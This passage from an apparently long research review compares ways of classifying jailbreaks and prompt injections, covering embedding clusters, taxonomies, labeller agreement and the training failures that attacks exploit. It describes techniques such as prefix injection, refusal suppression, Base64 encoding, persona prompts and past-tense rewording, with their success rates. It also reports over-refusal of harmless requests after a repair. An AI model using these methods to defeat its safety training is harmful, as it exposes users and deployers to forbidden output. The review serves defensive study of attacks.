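where Φ is the encoder, J the full jailbreak prompt and I the bare request. They adapted the idea from research that subtracts a model's internal activations, which works only on models whose internals are open to inspection. An embedding needs just the text. Wang and colleagues group jailbreaks by Δ, use the silhouette score to evaluate the grouping, and report that Δ separates different jailbreak methods. Their prompts came from four such methods, each with characteristic templates, so the groups could reflect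 either strategies or the stock phrases of each method.

In the four-number example, subtraction removes the request completely. The bare soup request is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the bare cake request is (0, 2, 0, 0), so subtracting each from its ship's-cook prompt leaves (0, 0, 1, 0) for both, and their similarity rises from 0.2 to 1.

Subtracting the payload's embedding works less well if the encoder rescales every embedding to length 1, as many do. Suppose the template counts twice as much as the payload, as it might in a long jailbreak. Two prompts with the same template then have a similarity of 0.8 before subtraction and 0.72 after. The similarity falls because the rescaled payload embedding contains more of the payload's topic than the full prompt's embedding did, so subtraction leaves a negative amount of that topic behind. In the extreme case where the payload barely affects the full prompt's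 embedding, subtraction introduces the topic it was supposed to remove, and two prompts have a similarity of 0.5 whether they share only a template or only a payload.

Something similar could happen when an attacker encodes the payload. The embedding of a prompt with "onion soup" in Base64 may barely reflect the topic of soup, so subtracting the embedding of the plain request would introduce that topic instead of removing it. Even when subtraction works, it removes only the request and leaves the template's language, length, formatting and style.

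### Clusters and a hand-made taxonomy

The most thorough check on what such clusters represent comes from work on prompt injection, a related type of attack. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training, while a prompt injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Injection works because models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read. Many attacks are both, but some are only one. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, since no safety training forbids it. A role-play prompt sent to a model with no other instructions can be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there is nothing to override.

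*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents PIAtlas, a taxonomy of injections. Its six classes, which contain 34 techniques, correspond to what the attacker manipulates: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation, or the form of the response. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each of 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks with every technique it found. Damianakis and Psounis then clustered the same templates by their embeddings, without using the labels, and compared the two groupings.

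They replaced the payload with a placeholder before embedding. This avoids the over-correction that subtraction can cause, but it requires templates that separate cleanly from their payloads. They also instructed one of their encoders, F2LLM, to "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task."

To score the match, they mainly relied on adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much a template's cluster reveals about its labels. Random groupings score 0 on average and a perfect match scores 1. They ran k-means with 33 clusters, one for each technique that occurs in these templates, and let HDBSCAN choose its own number:

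| Encoder | Method | Clusters | Noise | Silhouette | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM with instruction | k-means | 33 | none | 0.122 | 0.514 |
| F2LLM | k-means | 33 | none | 0.091 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | k-means | 33 | none | 0.088 | 0.261 |
| F2LLM with instruction | HDBSCAN | 2 | 7% | 0.333 | 0.093 |
| F2LLM | HDBSCAN | 4 | 70% | 0.319 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | HDBSCAN | 16 | 81% | 0.403 | 0.014 |

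The instruction raised F2LLM's match with the taxonomy from 0.363 to 0.514. Qwen had no instruction, so the table doesn't show whether it would have improved as much.

All the k-means silhouettes are very low. A template with a silhouette of 0.122 is only about 12% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, so there are no clear gaps between the clusters. The HDBSCAN silhouettes are higher, but they exclude the templates that HDBSCAN discarded as noise. The highest silhouette in the table, 0.403, belongs to a clustering that leaves out four-fifths of the templates and matches the taxonomy hardly better than chance. The silhouette was more useful among methods that assign every template to a cluster, where the clustering with the highest silhouette also matched the taxonomy best.

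Damianakis and Psounis attribute the moderate match to the encoders. They consider the labels reliable because two labelling runs on 64 templates agreed almost completely. This argument is only partly convincing. The AMI treats each distinct set of techniques as a separate category, 631 in all, so two templates that differ in a single technique fall into different categories. When the first author labelled 300 templates by hand, his set of techniques matched Claude's exactly for only 56% of them. Over a third of these templates came from a competition whose attacks tend to combine more classes. A perfect score was also impossible with 33 clusters and 631 categories.

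### Strategy or source?

Templates in one benchmark often use the same few techniques, so a clustering could match the taxonomy fairly well just by separating the templates by benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis tested this by grouping the templates by benchmark and scoring that grouping in the same way, which gave an AMI of 0.40. Averaged over five runs, k-means reached 0.51 on F2LLM with the instruction, 0.34 on F2LLM without it, and 0.25 on Qwen. Without the instruction, grouping by benchmark matched the taxonomy better than the clusters did.

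Part of the advantage came from the ASB benchmark, which supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. Without ASB, F2LLM with the instruction scored only slightly higher than grouping by benchmark, 0.37 to 0.32.

They also counted how often two templates shared a cluster, using k-means on F2LLM with the instruction:

| Pair of templates | Share a cluster |
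|---|---|
| Same benchmark, same techniques | 47.8% |
| Same benchmark, different techniques | 9.3% |
| Different benchmarks, same techniques | 0.2% |
| Any two templates | 4.8% |

Within a benchmark, the clusters follow technique. In ASB, for example, a coarser clustering of the same embeddings divided the templates by wrapper, not by the 400 tool names. But two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques were far less likely to share a cluster than two templates picked at random. Each benchmark has its own style, and even an encoder explicitly instructed to represent strategy separated templates by that style first.

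This is a serious problem for anyone using clusters to decide whether a new jailbreak is a variant of an old one. The new jailbreak will usually come from a different author or attack program, and the 0.2% figure suggests that embeddings are a poor way to recognize a familiar technique when the source changes. The evidence comes from injection templates, many of them mass-produced, and jailbreaks by individual users might be less uniform within a source. Damianakis and Psounis left dedicated jailbreak benchmarks out of their data, so someone would have to repeat the test on those. The same kind of baseline would also work for other factors, such as prompt length or payload topic. Grouping prompts by each factor and scoring the groups against the technique labels would show how much of an apparent match has nothing to do with strategy.

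### How many clusters are there?

The number of clusters found in the 4,663 templates depends on how they are embedded and clustered. HDBSCAN found 2, 4 or 16, depending on the encoder and the instruction. The researchers set k-means to produce 33. For a two-dimensional map of the templates, they tried every number from 8 to 40 and kept the one with the highest silhouette score, which was 10. The same F2LLM embeddings, made with the instruction, therefore yielded 2, 10 or 33 clusters.

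The meaning of a similarity cut-off also depends on the encoder, which is another drawback. One encoder may give two unrelated English prompts a similarity of 0.2 and another may give them 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.75 can be strict with the first encoder and lenient with the second. Before using a cut-off, a researcher could take the same encoder, treat payloads the same way, and measure the similarity of prompts known to be edits of one another and of prompts known to be unrelated. If the two ranges overlap heavily, no cut-off will separate variants from new jailbreaks.

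## When do researchers call a technique new?

Even a perfect clustering would not show what the prompts in each cluster have in common. To say that two jailbreaks use the same technique, researchers have to define the techniques and decide which prompts use each one. A taxonomy is an organized set of these definitions. Whether a jailbreak counts as new depends on the taxonomy and its rule for prompts that fit several definitions.

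Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 other taxonomies, standards and label schemes for prompt injections and jailbreaks, dating from 2022 to September 2026. All of them include something about how attackers construct the text, but no two classify it the same way. One lists 29 techniques, another five. Most either sort attacks mainly by something else, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model, or mix several principles.

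### Building a taxonomy

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026), written for the MLCommons benchmark, explains in unusual detail how to build a taxonomy. It first requires every division to be based on how the attacker manipulates a single prompt. This excludes divisions by type of harm, because the same trick can be used to ask about weapons or drugs. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) also separates technique from intended harm, but it divides techniques by level of language, from spelling and vocabulary to grammar, meaning and use in context. Two taxonomies can therefore both sort by technique and still produce different classes.

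Maple and colleagues then drafted a tree of classes from earlier taxonomies and tried to place real attacks in it. When an attack fitted two branches or none, they first tightened the definitions. If that didn't help, they split, merged or added branches and sorted all the attacks again. Each division in the tree comes with a sentence stating what separates its branches. The work ends when a full pass requires no changes and every attack has exactly one place. At the top of the finished tree are four branches:

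- Perturbation changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning, for example by misspelling or paraphrase.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in an encoding or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers work in plain language, for example by assigning a persona or telling the model to ignore its rules.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, such as harmless context placed before a harmful request.

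Maple and colleagues want a prompt's class to depend only on what an observer can see in the prompt, but they break this rule at least once. Under perturbation, they separate edits made by hand for one prompt from edits designed for reuse, which usually come from automated rewriting. A person and a program could produce the same paraphrase, which would then belong in two classes.

### One prompt in five schemes

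In the earlier example, a developer trained a model to refuse questions about cooking. Suppose a prompt tells this model to answer as a ship's cook, says the answers are for a study of naval diets, and gives the question in Base64, and that researchers have seen each of these three tricks before, but never together.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* presents an early scheme that groups ten patterns into three types: pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. A prompt can have several patterns and several types. Pretending changes the setting of the conversation, and attention shifting gives the model a different task, such as working out what a Python function would print. Privilege escalation, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), persuades the model that it has special powers or is in a mode where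 the restrictions don't apply.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) presents a hierarchy of seven families containing 31 second-level techniques, some of them subdivided further. A conversation gets a label for every technique in it.

The *Jailbreak Taxonomy* from 0din, which pays bounties for flaws in AI models, has three levels: category, strategy and technique. It builds on *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews about attacking language models. The study divides attackers' strategies into language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems.

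*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by how the prompt is produced. It first separates attacks that change the forbidden question from those that change only the model's generation settings. It then divides the first group into five categories. Human-based prompts come from the internet, and obfuscation-based prompts use something like a translation or an encoding. The other three categories use automated methods: a search that mutates existing prompts, a search guided by feedback such as scores, and a language model fine-tuned to write attacks.

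None of these works classifies the ship's-cook prompt, so the placements below are inferences from their definitions:

| Scheme | Ship's cook | Naval study | Base64 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* | Pretending | Pretending | Perhaps attention shifting | One or two types |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Role play | Benign context framing | Linguistic encoding | Three techniques in two families |
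| 0din, using the five groups from the interviews | Fictionalizing | Rhetoric or fictionalizing | Language | Two or three categories |
| Maple and colleagues | Overt carriers | Composition and ordering | Encoding abuse | One class, or left out |
| Chu and colleagues | Depends on the prompt's origin | Depends on the prompt's origin | Obfuscation-based | One class |

If "new" means belonging to a class with no earlier members, the prompt isn't new in any of these schemes. The schemes differ on which older jailbreaks it is a variant of. In Maple and colleagues' scheme, it is a variant of other persona prompts if the persona is dominant, and of other encoded prompts if the encoding is.

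In Chu and colleagues' scheme, a prompt's class can depend more on its origin than on its content. They do classify one mixture by content, filing under obfuscation an attack called Combination, which adds instructions about the opening and style of the answer to a Base64 request. But their human-based class consists of prompts found online, so the ship's-cook prompt would qualify if a user had posted it on a forum. If a program had produced the same text from older templates, it would belong with the mutation searches. Classifying prompts by origin is useful for someone who wants to know what resources an attacker needs, but less useful for a defender who has only the text.

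The three-type scheme has a different drawback. Of its 78 prompts, five (6.41%) use attention shifting and 14 (17.96%) use privilege escalation, so at least 59 must use pretending alone. Many of the others use pretending too. Because pretending covers at least three-quarters of the prompts, classifying a new jailbreak as pretending does little to distinguish it from them.

### One label or several

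Maple and colleagues allow only one label per prompt because a prompt with two would count twice in the statistics, and success rates for each class would be harder to compare between releases. A mixed prompt goes under its dominant mechanism, but reading the prompt may not be enough to tell which mechanism is dominant. One would have to remove the parts one at a time and see when the attack stops working, and the answer could vary by model.

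Chu and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. On GPT-4, plain Base64 succeeded on 49% of forbidden questions and Combination on 74%, so the added instructions apparently made a large difference. On Vicuna-7B, the success rates were 15% and 13%.

If no mechanism is clearly dominant, Maple and colleagues leave the prompt out and reserve it for a later version of the taxonomy. This makes it easier to give every attack exactly one place, as they require. But the rule could exclude many attacks, because mixing techniques is normal. In *AutoPI*, their follow-up on automated attacks, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report that the median template in their prompt injection collection spans two classes and three techniques. Many of those templates could still have a dominant mechanism, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks the rule would exclude.

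Jailbreak conversations also mix techniques from different families. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. The students used no technique in 110 of these, and in another 51 they relied on triggers that earlier researchers had found automatically. Across the remaining 1,203 conversations, the totals for the seven families add up to 2,296, an average of 1.9 families per conversation.

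Multiple labels preserve this information but make it hard to say which technique was responsible for a success. Of the 1,364 attacks, 185 succeeded, but the successes listed for the seven families add up to 311. The 15.1% success rate for impersonation and fiction, for instance, includes conversations in which another family may have been mainly responsible.

The labels group some prompts that edit distance separates. Shen and colleagues' method split DAN prompts among several communities, but Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN as a single combination of fictional framing and goal-conflicting attacks, which give the model incompatible aims.

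When a prompt can have several labels, researchers also have to decide whether a new combination of old techniques counts as a new technique. If it does, new techniques will be very common. There are 4,495 ways to choose three techniques from 31, and the injection templates in PIAtlas already contain 631 different sets of techniques. A stricter rule would count a combination as new only if it succeeds where each of its parts fails. Researchers couldn't apply that rule from labels alone, because they would have to test each part separately.

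### Ruling on novelty

In *JailbreakHunter*, human experts decided whether a prompt was new by comparing it with its closest matches. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) have a language model make this decision. They aim to train a defence that explains how a prompt disguises its purpose. They analysed 13 attack methods and broke them down into 21 "meta-operations", such as translation, reversing the text, and embedding a request in a fictional scenario.

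The defence first learns to recognize these 21. In a second stage, it learns by trial and error and earns a bonus for proposing operations that are not on the list:

bonus = min(α × H, |r| / κ)

H is the model's average uncertainty over the words that name the operation, r is its ordinary reward relative to other attempts at the same prompt, and α and κ are constants. The second term limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward. If the operation is already on the list, the bonus is zero.

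A second language model receives the list and the candidate and labels the candidate "Known" or "Novel". A candidate is known if it is equivalent to a listed operation in function or meaning, and novel if nobody could reasonably map it to one.

How often the model answers "Novel" will depend heavily on how broad the listed operations are. "General Scenario Construction" covers any broad fictional or hypothetical context, including the ship's cook and probably the naval study. Another operation explicitly covers Base64. Every part of the example prompt is therefore known, and because the model judges each operation separately, combining them does not count as novel. But the list also has separate entries for scenarios built around code, word puzzles and encryption, so it seems defensible to count a scenario built around a chess problem either as a new entry of the same kind or as another general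 scenario.

The training also creates an incentive to give known operations new names, as GPT-4 sometimes did with tactics in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. If the judging model mistook a new name for a new operation, the defence would get a bonus for relabelling a known one. The cap limits this effect, and the ordinary reward includes a check that each proposed operation corresponds to something in the prompt.

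Pu and colleagues use "unseen" in another sense when they choose attacks for testing. One of their unseen attacks, QueryAttack, puts the request into a structured query language, although their list of operations already includes embedding a request in formats such as code or JSON. So an attack can be unseen as a published method even if it uses an operation they have already studied.

Maple and colleagues set a higher bar for adding a class. When an attack fits no existing class and refining the definitions doesn't help, they write down what is different about it, propose a new branch, and look for other attacks that use the same trick. They keep the branch only if it explains something the old tree didn't and still sorts attacks by how the prompt works. This keeps the taxonomy from filling up with classes that contain only one attack, but the first example of a new technique may go without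 a class until somebody finds a second.

Organizations that pay for jailbreak reports must also decide whether a report duplicates an earlier one. Suppose a bounty programme has paid for the ship's-cook template, then receives a version with a hotel chef and another that gives the ship's cook a question in Base64. If it compares wording, it may pay for both new reports, and people could earn money by changing the character's job. If it compares broad categories, it may reject the Base64 report, even though a filter that stops the original template might miss an encoded question.

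0din's three-level taxonomy allows a compromise, such as treating two reports as duplicates when they share a technique. But the taxonomy page has no rule for duplicates, and the middle level, strategy, would be a poor basis for one. The page defines strategies as high-level plans that may include aims, such as exposing biases or obtaining a particular type of response. Two reports could describe the same method but fall under different strategies because the attackers had different aims.

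### Do labellers agree?

A ruling that something is new isn't worth much if another person would have chosen different labels. To measure agreement, researchers often use kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the share of prompts on which the labellers agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance.

Suppose two people sort prompts into four equally common classes and agree on 70% of them. Chance alone would give 25%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.6. If the four classes are then merged into two pairs, raw agreement can't fall, because identical labels remain identical, but chance agreement rises to 50%. If a third of the disagreements were between classes that are now merged, raw agreement rises to 80% and kappa stays at 0.6. Kappa rises to 0.7 if half of them were, and falls to 0.4 if none were. Merging classes therefore makes labels more reliable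 by this measure only when it removes enough of the disagreements, which in this example means more than a third.

In prompt injection, model annotators seem to agree more on coarser labels. Damianakis and Psounis report agreement between models of 0.84 on the finest labels, 0.90 on the middle level and 0.96 on the coarsest. However, language models that read the same definitions may make the same mistakes. Claude's labels exactly matched the first author's in only 56% of cases. Exact match is a stricter measure, but the result still suggests that agreement between models overstates agreement with people.

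*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) found the opposite pattern when six language models labelled attack prompts. Agreement between the models (kappa) was at least 0.60 for narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking, but only 0.37 for the broad category of malware. These categories describe the attacker's goal, not how the prompt works, so the result may not apply to techniques. The low agreement on malware may also be due more to overlap than breadth, since a keylogger is a kind of malware and a labeller who has to choose between the two could defend either choice. Remote code execution, another narrow category, had high agreement between models but caused more disagreement when two human experts checked a sample of 300 prompts.

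Giarrusso and colleagues don't report how often two people chose the same labels for a conversation. They did ask GPT-5 to identify the techniques in 91 successful ones, and measured recall, the share of the human labels that it found:

| Instructions to GPT-5 | Family | Technique | Subdivision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the taxonomy | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| With the taxonomy | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

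GPT-5 did best on the seven families, but it missed about three-quarters of the human labels even when given the taxonomy. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-5 was told to name techniques likely to make the model comply in its next answer, whereas the human labels cover every technique in the conversation. There was no second human labeller, so how much of the gap comes from GPT-5's errors is unknown.

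Agreement between taxonomies is even harder to assess. Giarrusso and colleagues link many of their classes to earlier ones. For example, they match their impersonation family to the older "pretending" type and note that one of its techniques only partly overlaps with a category called "joking pretext". These links compare definitions, so they don't show how often two taxonomies would group the same prompts together. Researchers could measure this by labeling one set of prompts under both taxonomies and comparing the groupings with a measure like adjusted mutual information, which Damianakis and Psounis used for clusters.

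### Fine and coarse classes

The main argument for dividing attacks into fine classes is that defenders need to know what to test. Damianakis and Psounis make this argument in terms of a model's weakest point, measuring its robustness to each class as the share of test scenarios in which it withstands the best attacker limited to that class. A model that is 90% robust to one class and 40% robust to another can be at most 40% robust against an attacker who can use either, but an evaluation that covers only the first class will report 90%.

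Attackers don't necessarily find the class of techniques a model is weak against on their own. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use turn injection, a way of forging the structure of a conversation. The unrestricted attacker presumably did worse because it had used its attempts on other techniques.

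Damianakis and Psounis's attack program, AutoPI, writes an injection for each of the 132 finest classes in the PIAtlas taxonomy and reworks those that fail. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, it found a working injection for more than 90% of the taxonomy's 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B. No other attacker they tested got above 65%. This comparison favours AutoPI, because the researchers score coverage with the same taxonomy that guides its search. The tests still show that success rate and variety are different. When the researchers set AutoPI to refine one strong starting injection, it succeeded in fewer attempts but with fewer techniques.

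Attacks in the same broad class can also differ greatly in how often they succeed. Chu and colleagues classify both Base64 and DrAttack, which swaps in harmless-looking synonyms, as obfuscation. Base64 had an average attack success rate of 16% across nine models, and DrAttack had 63%. A developer who tested only Base64 could wrongly conclude that the model resists obfuscation.

However, fine classes soon have too little data. In Giarrusso and colleagues' 1,364 conversations, the technique students most often used by itself was presenting the request in a harmless context, and it appeared alone in only 51. The next two techniques appeared alone in 41 and 36. These conversations were spread over nine tasks, so there are too few to learn much about any one technique on any one task. Fine classes also change more as new attacks appear, which makes it harder to compare results from year to year.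 Maple and colleagues deal with this by keeping the meaning of the upper branches fixed, adding new classes only at the bottom, and leaving already classified attacks where they are.

If the classes are nested, a researcher can label prompts at the finest level and merge the labels later. Splitting broad labels later would mean reading every prompt again. With nested classes, a jailbreak can also be new at one level and old at another. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, have a separate subdivision for prompts that make the model play two characters who speak in turn. The first such prompt would have been new at that level, but one level up it was another case of role play.

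## Do two jailbreaks exploit the same failure of safety training?

A technique label describes what an attacker does to a prompt, but patching against the technique means changing the model. If two techniques exploit the same weakness in training, fixing it should stop both, however different the prompts look. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two such weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Researchers still sort attacks by them, for example in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

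### Where the two failures come from

According to Wei and colleagues, a chatbot's training has three objectives. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and later stages teach it to follow users' instructions and refuse certain requests.

Competing objectives arise when a prompt forces the model to choose between the forbidden answer and a response that its pretraining and instruction-following objectives heavily penalize. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. Refusals hardly ever follow such a phrase in the pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids apologies and words such as "cannot", which rules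 out the usual ways of declining.

Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training. A model may therefore understand a kind of request that it never learned to refuse. The main example is a request encoded in Base64, which large models learn to read during pretraining. Wei and colleagues think safety training probably doesn't include such unnatural inputs.

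A simplified training objective shows how the two failures differ. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4. Its training rewarded good answers, penalized drifting away from the starting model, and also rewarded predicting pretraining text well. Without this last part, the aim is to maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model,

where β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's odds of refusing by a factor s:

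odds of refusing after training = s × odds before training, with s = exp(Δ/β).

Here Δ is how much more reward a refusal earns than a forbidden answer.

Suppose s is 1,000, and the starting model answers a plain request for an onion soup recipe ten times as often as it refuses. After training, the model refuses 100 times as often as it answers, so the request succeeds about 1% of the time. Now suppose that demanding an opening phrase makes the starting model 10,000 times as likely to answer as to refuse. After training, it is still ten times as likely to answer, so the attack succeeds 91% of the time.

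A Base64 request could have the same 91% success rate for a different reason. The starting model again answers ten times as often as it refuses, but if safety training has no effect on encoded requests, s is 1 and the odds don't change. Real training never reaches the ideal solution exactly, and outsiders can't measure s for a commercial model. Still, the example shows that a success rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

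### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested their account by using it to design attacks. They tried 30 methods, including a control that repeated the request unchanged, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. The main set had 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's data on attempts to provoke its models. They labelled every answer by hand. These are some of the success rates:

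| Attack | Cause | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening phrase | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| "Hello!" as the opening phrase | Control | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | Control | 0% | 0% |
| Ban on long words | Competing objectives | 22% | 25% |
| AIM, a persona from JailbreakChat | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
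| Base64 | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Leetspeak (numbers and symbols for letters) | Mismatched generalization | 9% | 0% |
| Many unrelated requests in a row | Mismatched generalization | 44% | 47% |
| Opening phrase, refusal suppression and Base64 | Both | 56% | 66% |
| The same with limits on style and format, and a request for website content | Both | 94% | 81% |

For every request, at least one attack worked on each of the three models. A second test used 317 requests that GPT-4 wrote and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The largest combination of attacks succeeded on 93% of them against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude. All three models are long out of date, so the results now matter mainly as a test of the account.

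The controls show that the exact phrase and rules matter, although the numbers are small. On GPT-4, the agreeable phrase worked on seven requests and "Hello!" worked on two. The controls don't show why the phrase matters. An attack designed around one principle can work for a different reason, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

On Claude, a combination of three attacks succeeded on some requests where none of the three succeeded alone. The opening phrase, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded separately on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, so between them they covered at most 17. The combination succeeded on 21, including at least four where no single attack had worked, as the stricter rule for calling a combination new would require. On GPT-4, the separate successes add up to more than the combination's 18, so the same inference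 isn't possible.

The failure that a jailbreak exploits depends on the model as well as the prompt. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 succeeded on only 3% of requests, and 91% of outcomes were unclear because the model couldn't follow the encoding. The attack works on GPT-4 by exploiting its ability to read Base64. The same prompt can therefore become a case of mismatched generalization when a developer releases a stronger model.

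### How the causes regroup jailbreaks

Sorting jailbreaks by the failure they exploit groups some prompts that differ in wording and technique, and can also separate prompts that look nearly identical. In ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, "onion soup" becomes "bavba fbhc". The same words in Base64 look almost entirely different, but both encodings exploit mismatched generalization if the model can read them and its safety training covers neither.

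| Pair of jailbreaks | Wording | Technique | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's-cook persona; agreeable opening phrase | Different | Different | Same |
| Question in Base64; question in ROT13 | Different | Both encodings | Same |
| Question in Base64; many unrelated requests in a row | Different | Different | Same |
| Ship's cook with a plain question; ship's cook with the question in Base64 | Similar | Partly the same | Partly the same |

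Personas and prescribed opening phrases both exploit competing objectives, because they set instruction following against safety. Wei and colleagues note that DAN combines the two by giving detailed instructions for playing a character and having the answer begin with the character's name. Technique taxonomies don't follow this grouping. Giarrusso and colleagues equate competing objectives with only one of their seven families, goal-conflicting attacks, and put role play in another.

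### A third cause and a mixed class

In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) keep both causes but define them by regions of text. They imagine giving all the pretraining data separate scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and harmfulness. The safety training data cover only part of this space. Competing objectives correspond to the region where responses are both helpful and harmful, and mismatched generalization to the regions that the safety data miss.

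They then add another failure, a lack of adversarial robustness, which occurs in harmful regions where safety data exist but are too sparse. They argue that neural networks learn some rules that merely fit noise in the training data, so a small change that wouldn't affect a person's response, such as a typo or a meaningless string at the end, can change the model's. A typical example is GCG, an attack that uses a model's internals to search for such a string. The string doesn't give the model a competing task that a reader could recognize, and the rest of the prompt is a plain request of the kind that safety training covers.

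A fourth class contains attacks that exploit at least two of these weaknesses. Counting only attacks on text, the classes compare as follows:

| Class | Number |
|---|---|
| Mismatched generalization | 11 |
| Competing objectives | 12 |
| Lack of robustness | 18 |
| Mixed | 10 |

Peláez-González and colleagues list the attacks in the last two classes in tables. The first two figures are counts of the works they cite when discussing each class, including two collections of prompts. One work appears under both mismatched generalization and mixed. Of the ten mixed attacks, three combine robustness with competing objectives, three combine robustness with mismatched generalization, two combine competing objectives with mismatched generalization, and two combine all three. The attacks of Wei and colleagues are in the mixed class.

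The new class, robustness, is the largest, but it is hard to separate from mismatched generalization. The two differ in degree, since one covers cases with too little safety data and the other covers cases with none. Wei and colleagues give replacing sensitive words with synonyms as an example of mismatched generalization, but Peláez-González and colleagues put such substitutions under robustness.

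The taxonomy's classes also seem to depend partly on how attackers produce a prompt, although the taxonomy aims to avoid this. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack, is classed under competing objectives. TAP, which explores a tree of revisions instead of a single line, is classed under robustness, but changing the search method doesn't obviously change the weakness that the final prompt exploits. AutoDAN is also under robustness, even though it starts from jailbreaks that people wrote, many of which use personas.

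A mixed class would cover prompts like the ship's cook with a Base64 question, which Maple and colleagues might leave out. But a defender couldn't tell from the class which part to patch, and it could include a great many attacks. Even Base64 alone may exploit more than one failure. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time and encoding only the answer 6%, while encoding both succeeded 34% of the time. Wei and colleagues explain that the part of the answer already written affects whether the model refuses, a property that prefix injection also exploits.

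### Can one tell the cause from the prompt?

Both explanations are claims about training, so a prompt can suggest why a jailbreak works but can't establish it. Researchers often classify similar attacks differently. Wei and colleagues put attacks that demand an agreeable opening phrase under competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues put a closely related attack, in which the attacker writes the phrase directly into the model's answer, under mismatched generalization. Peláez-González and colleagues also put most automated prompt-search attacks under robustness, but *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) puts attacks that search for the prompt most likely to produce a harmful answer under competing objectives.

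One way to settle such disagreements is to repair the model and see what worked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, studied an attack that simply turns a request into a question about how people did something in the past. With up to 20 rewordings per request, it raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, according to a GPT-4 judge. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. They tested it on 50 other requests:

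| Share of refusals in the training mix | Attack success | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the attack exploits mismatched generalization. The repair clearly extended to new past-tense requests, but they don't report testing it on harmless historical questions, so the model may have partly learned to refuse requests because they are in the past tense.

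They also note that the future tense worked less well than the past (61% on GPT-4o). Safety data may contain more requests about the future, or models may treat historical questions as more benign. OpenAI's o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, provide some support for the second explanation. In successful attacks, the model acknowledged in its summarized reasoning that the request might be harmful, but often answered anyway because the question was historical. A complete gap in safety training wouldn't explain this behavior very well.

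Another repair addresses conflict directly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argue that models have no clear sense of whether safety or helpfulness comes first. They added instructions to put safety first, with one example of a harmless question and one of a harmful question. The model also had to write a short analysis of whether answering would break the rule. They tested 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 questions each:

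| Attack type | ChatGPT before | ChatGPT after | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role to play | 93.8% | 2.5% | 70.6% | 1.9% |
| Altered question, such as Base64 | 21.2% | 2.5% | 21.2% | 1.2% |
| Altered question plus a jailbreak prompt | 5.0% | 0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| All 50 prompts | 66.4% | 3.6% | 48.3% | 3.1% |

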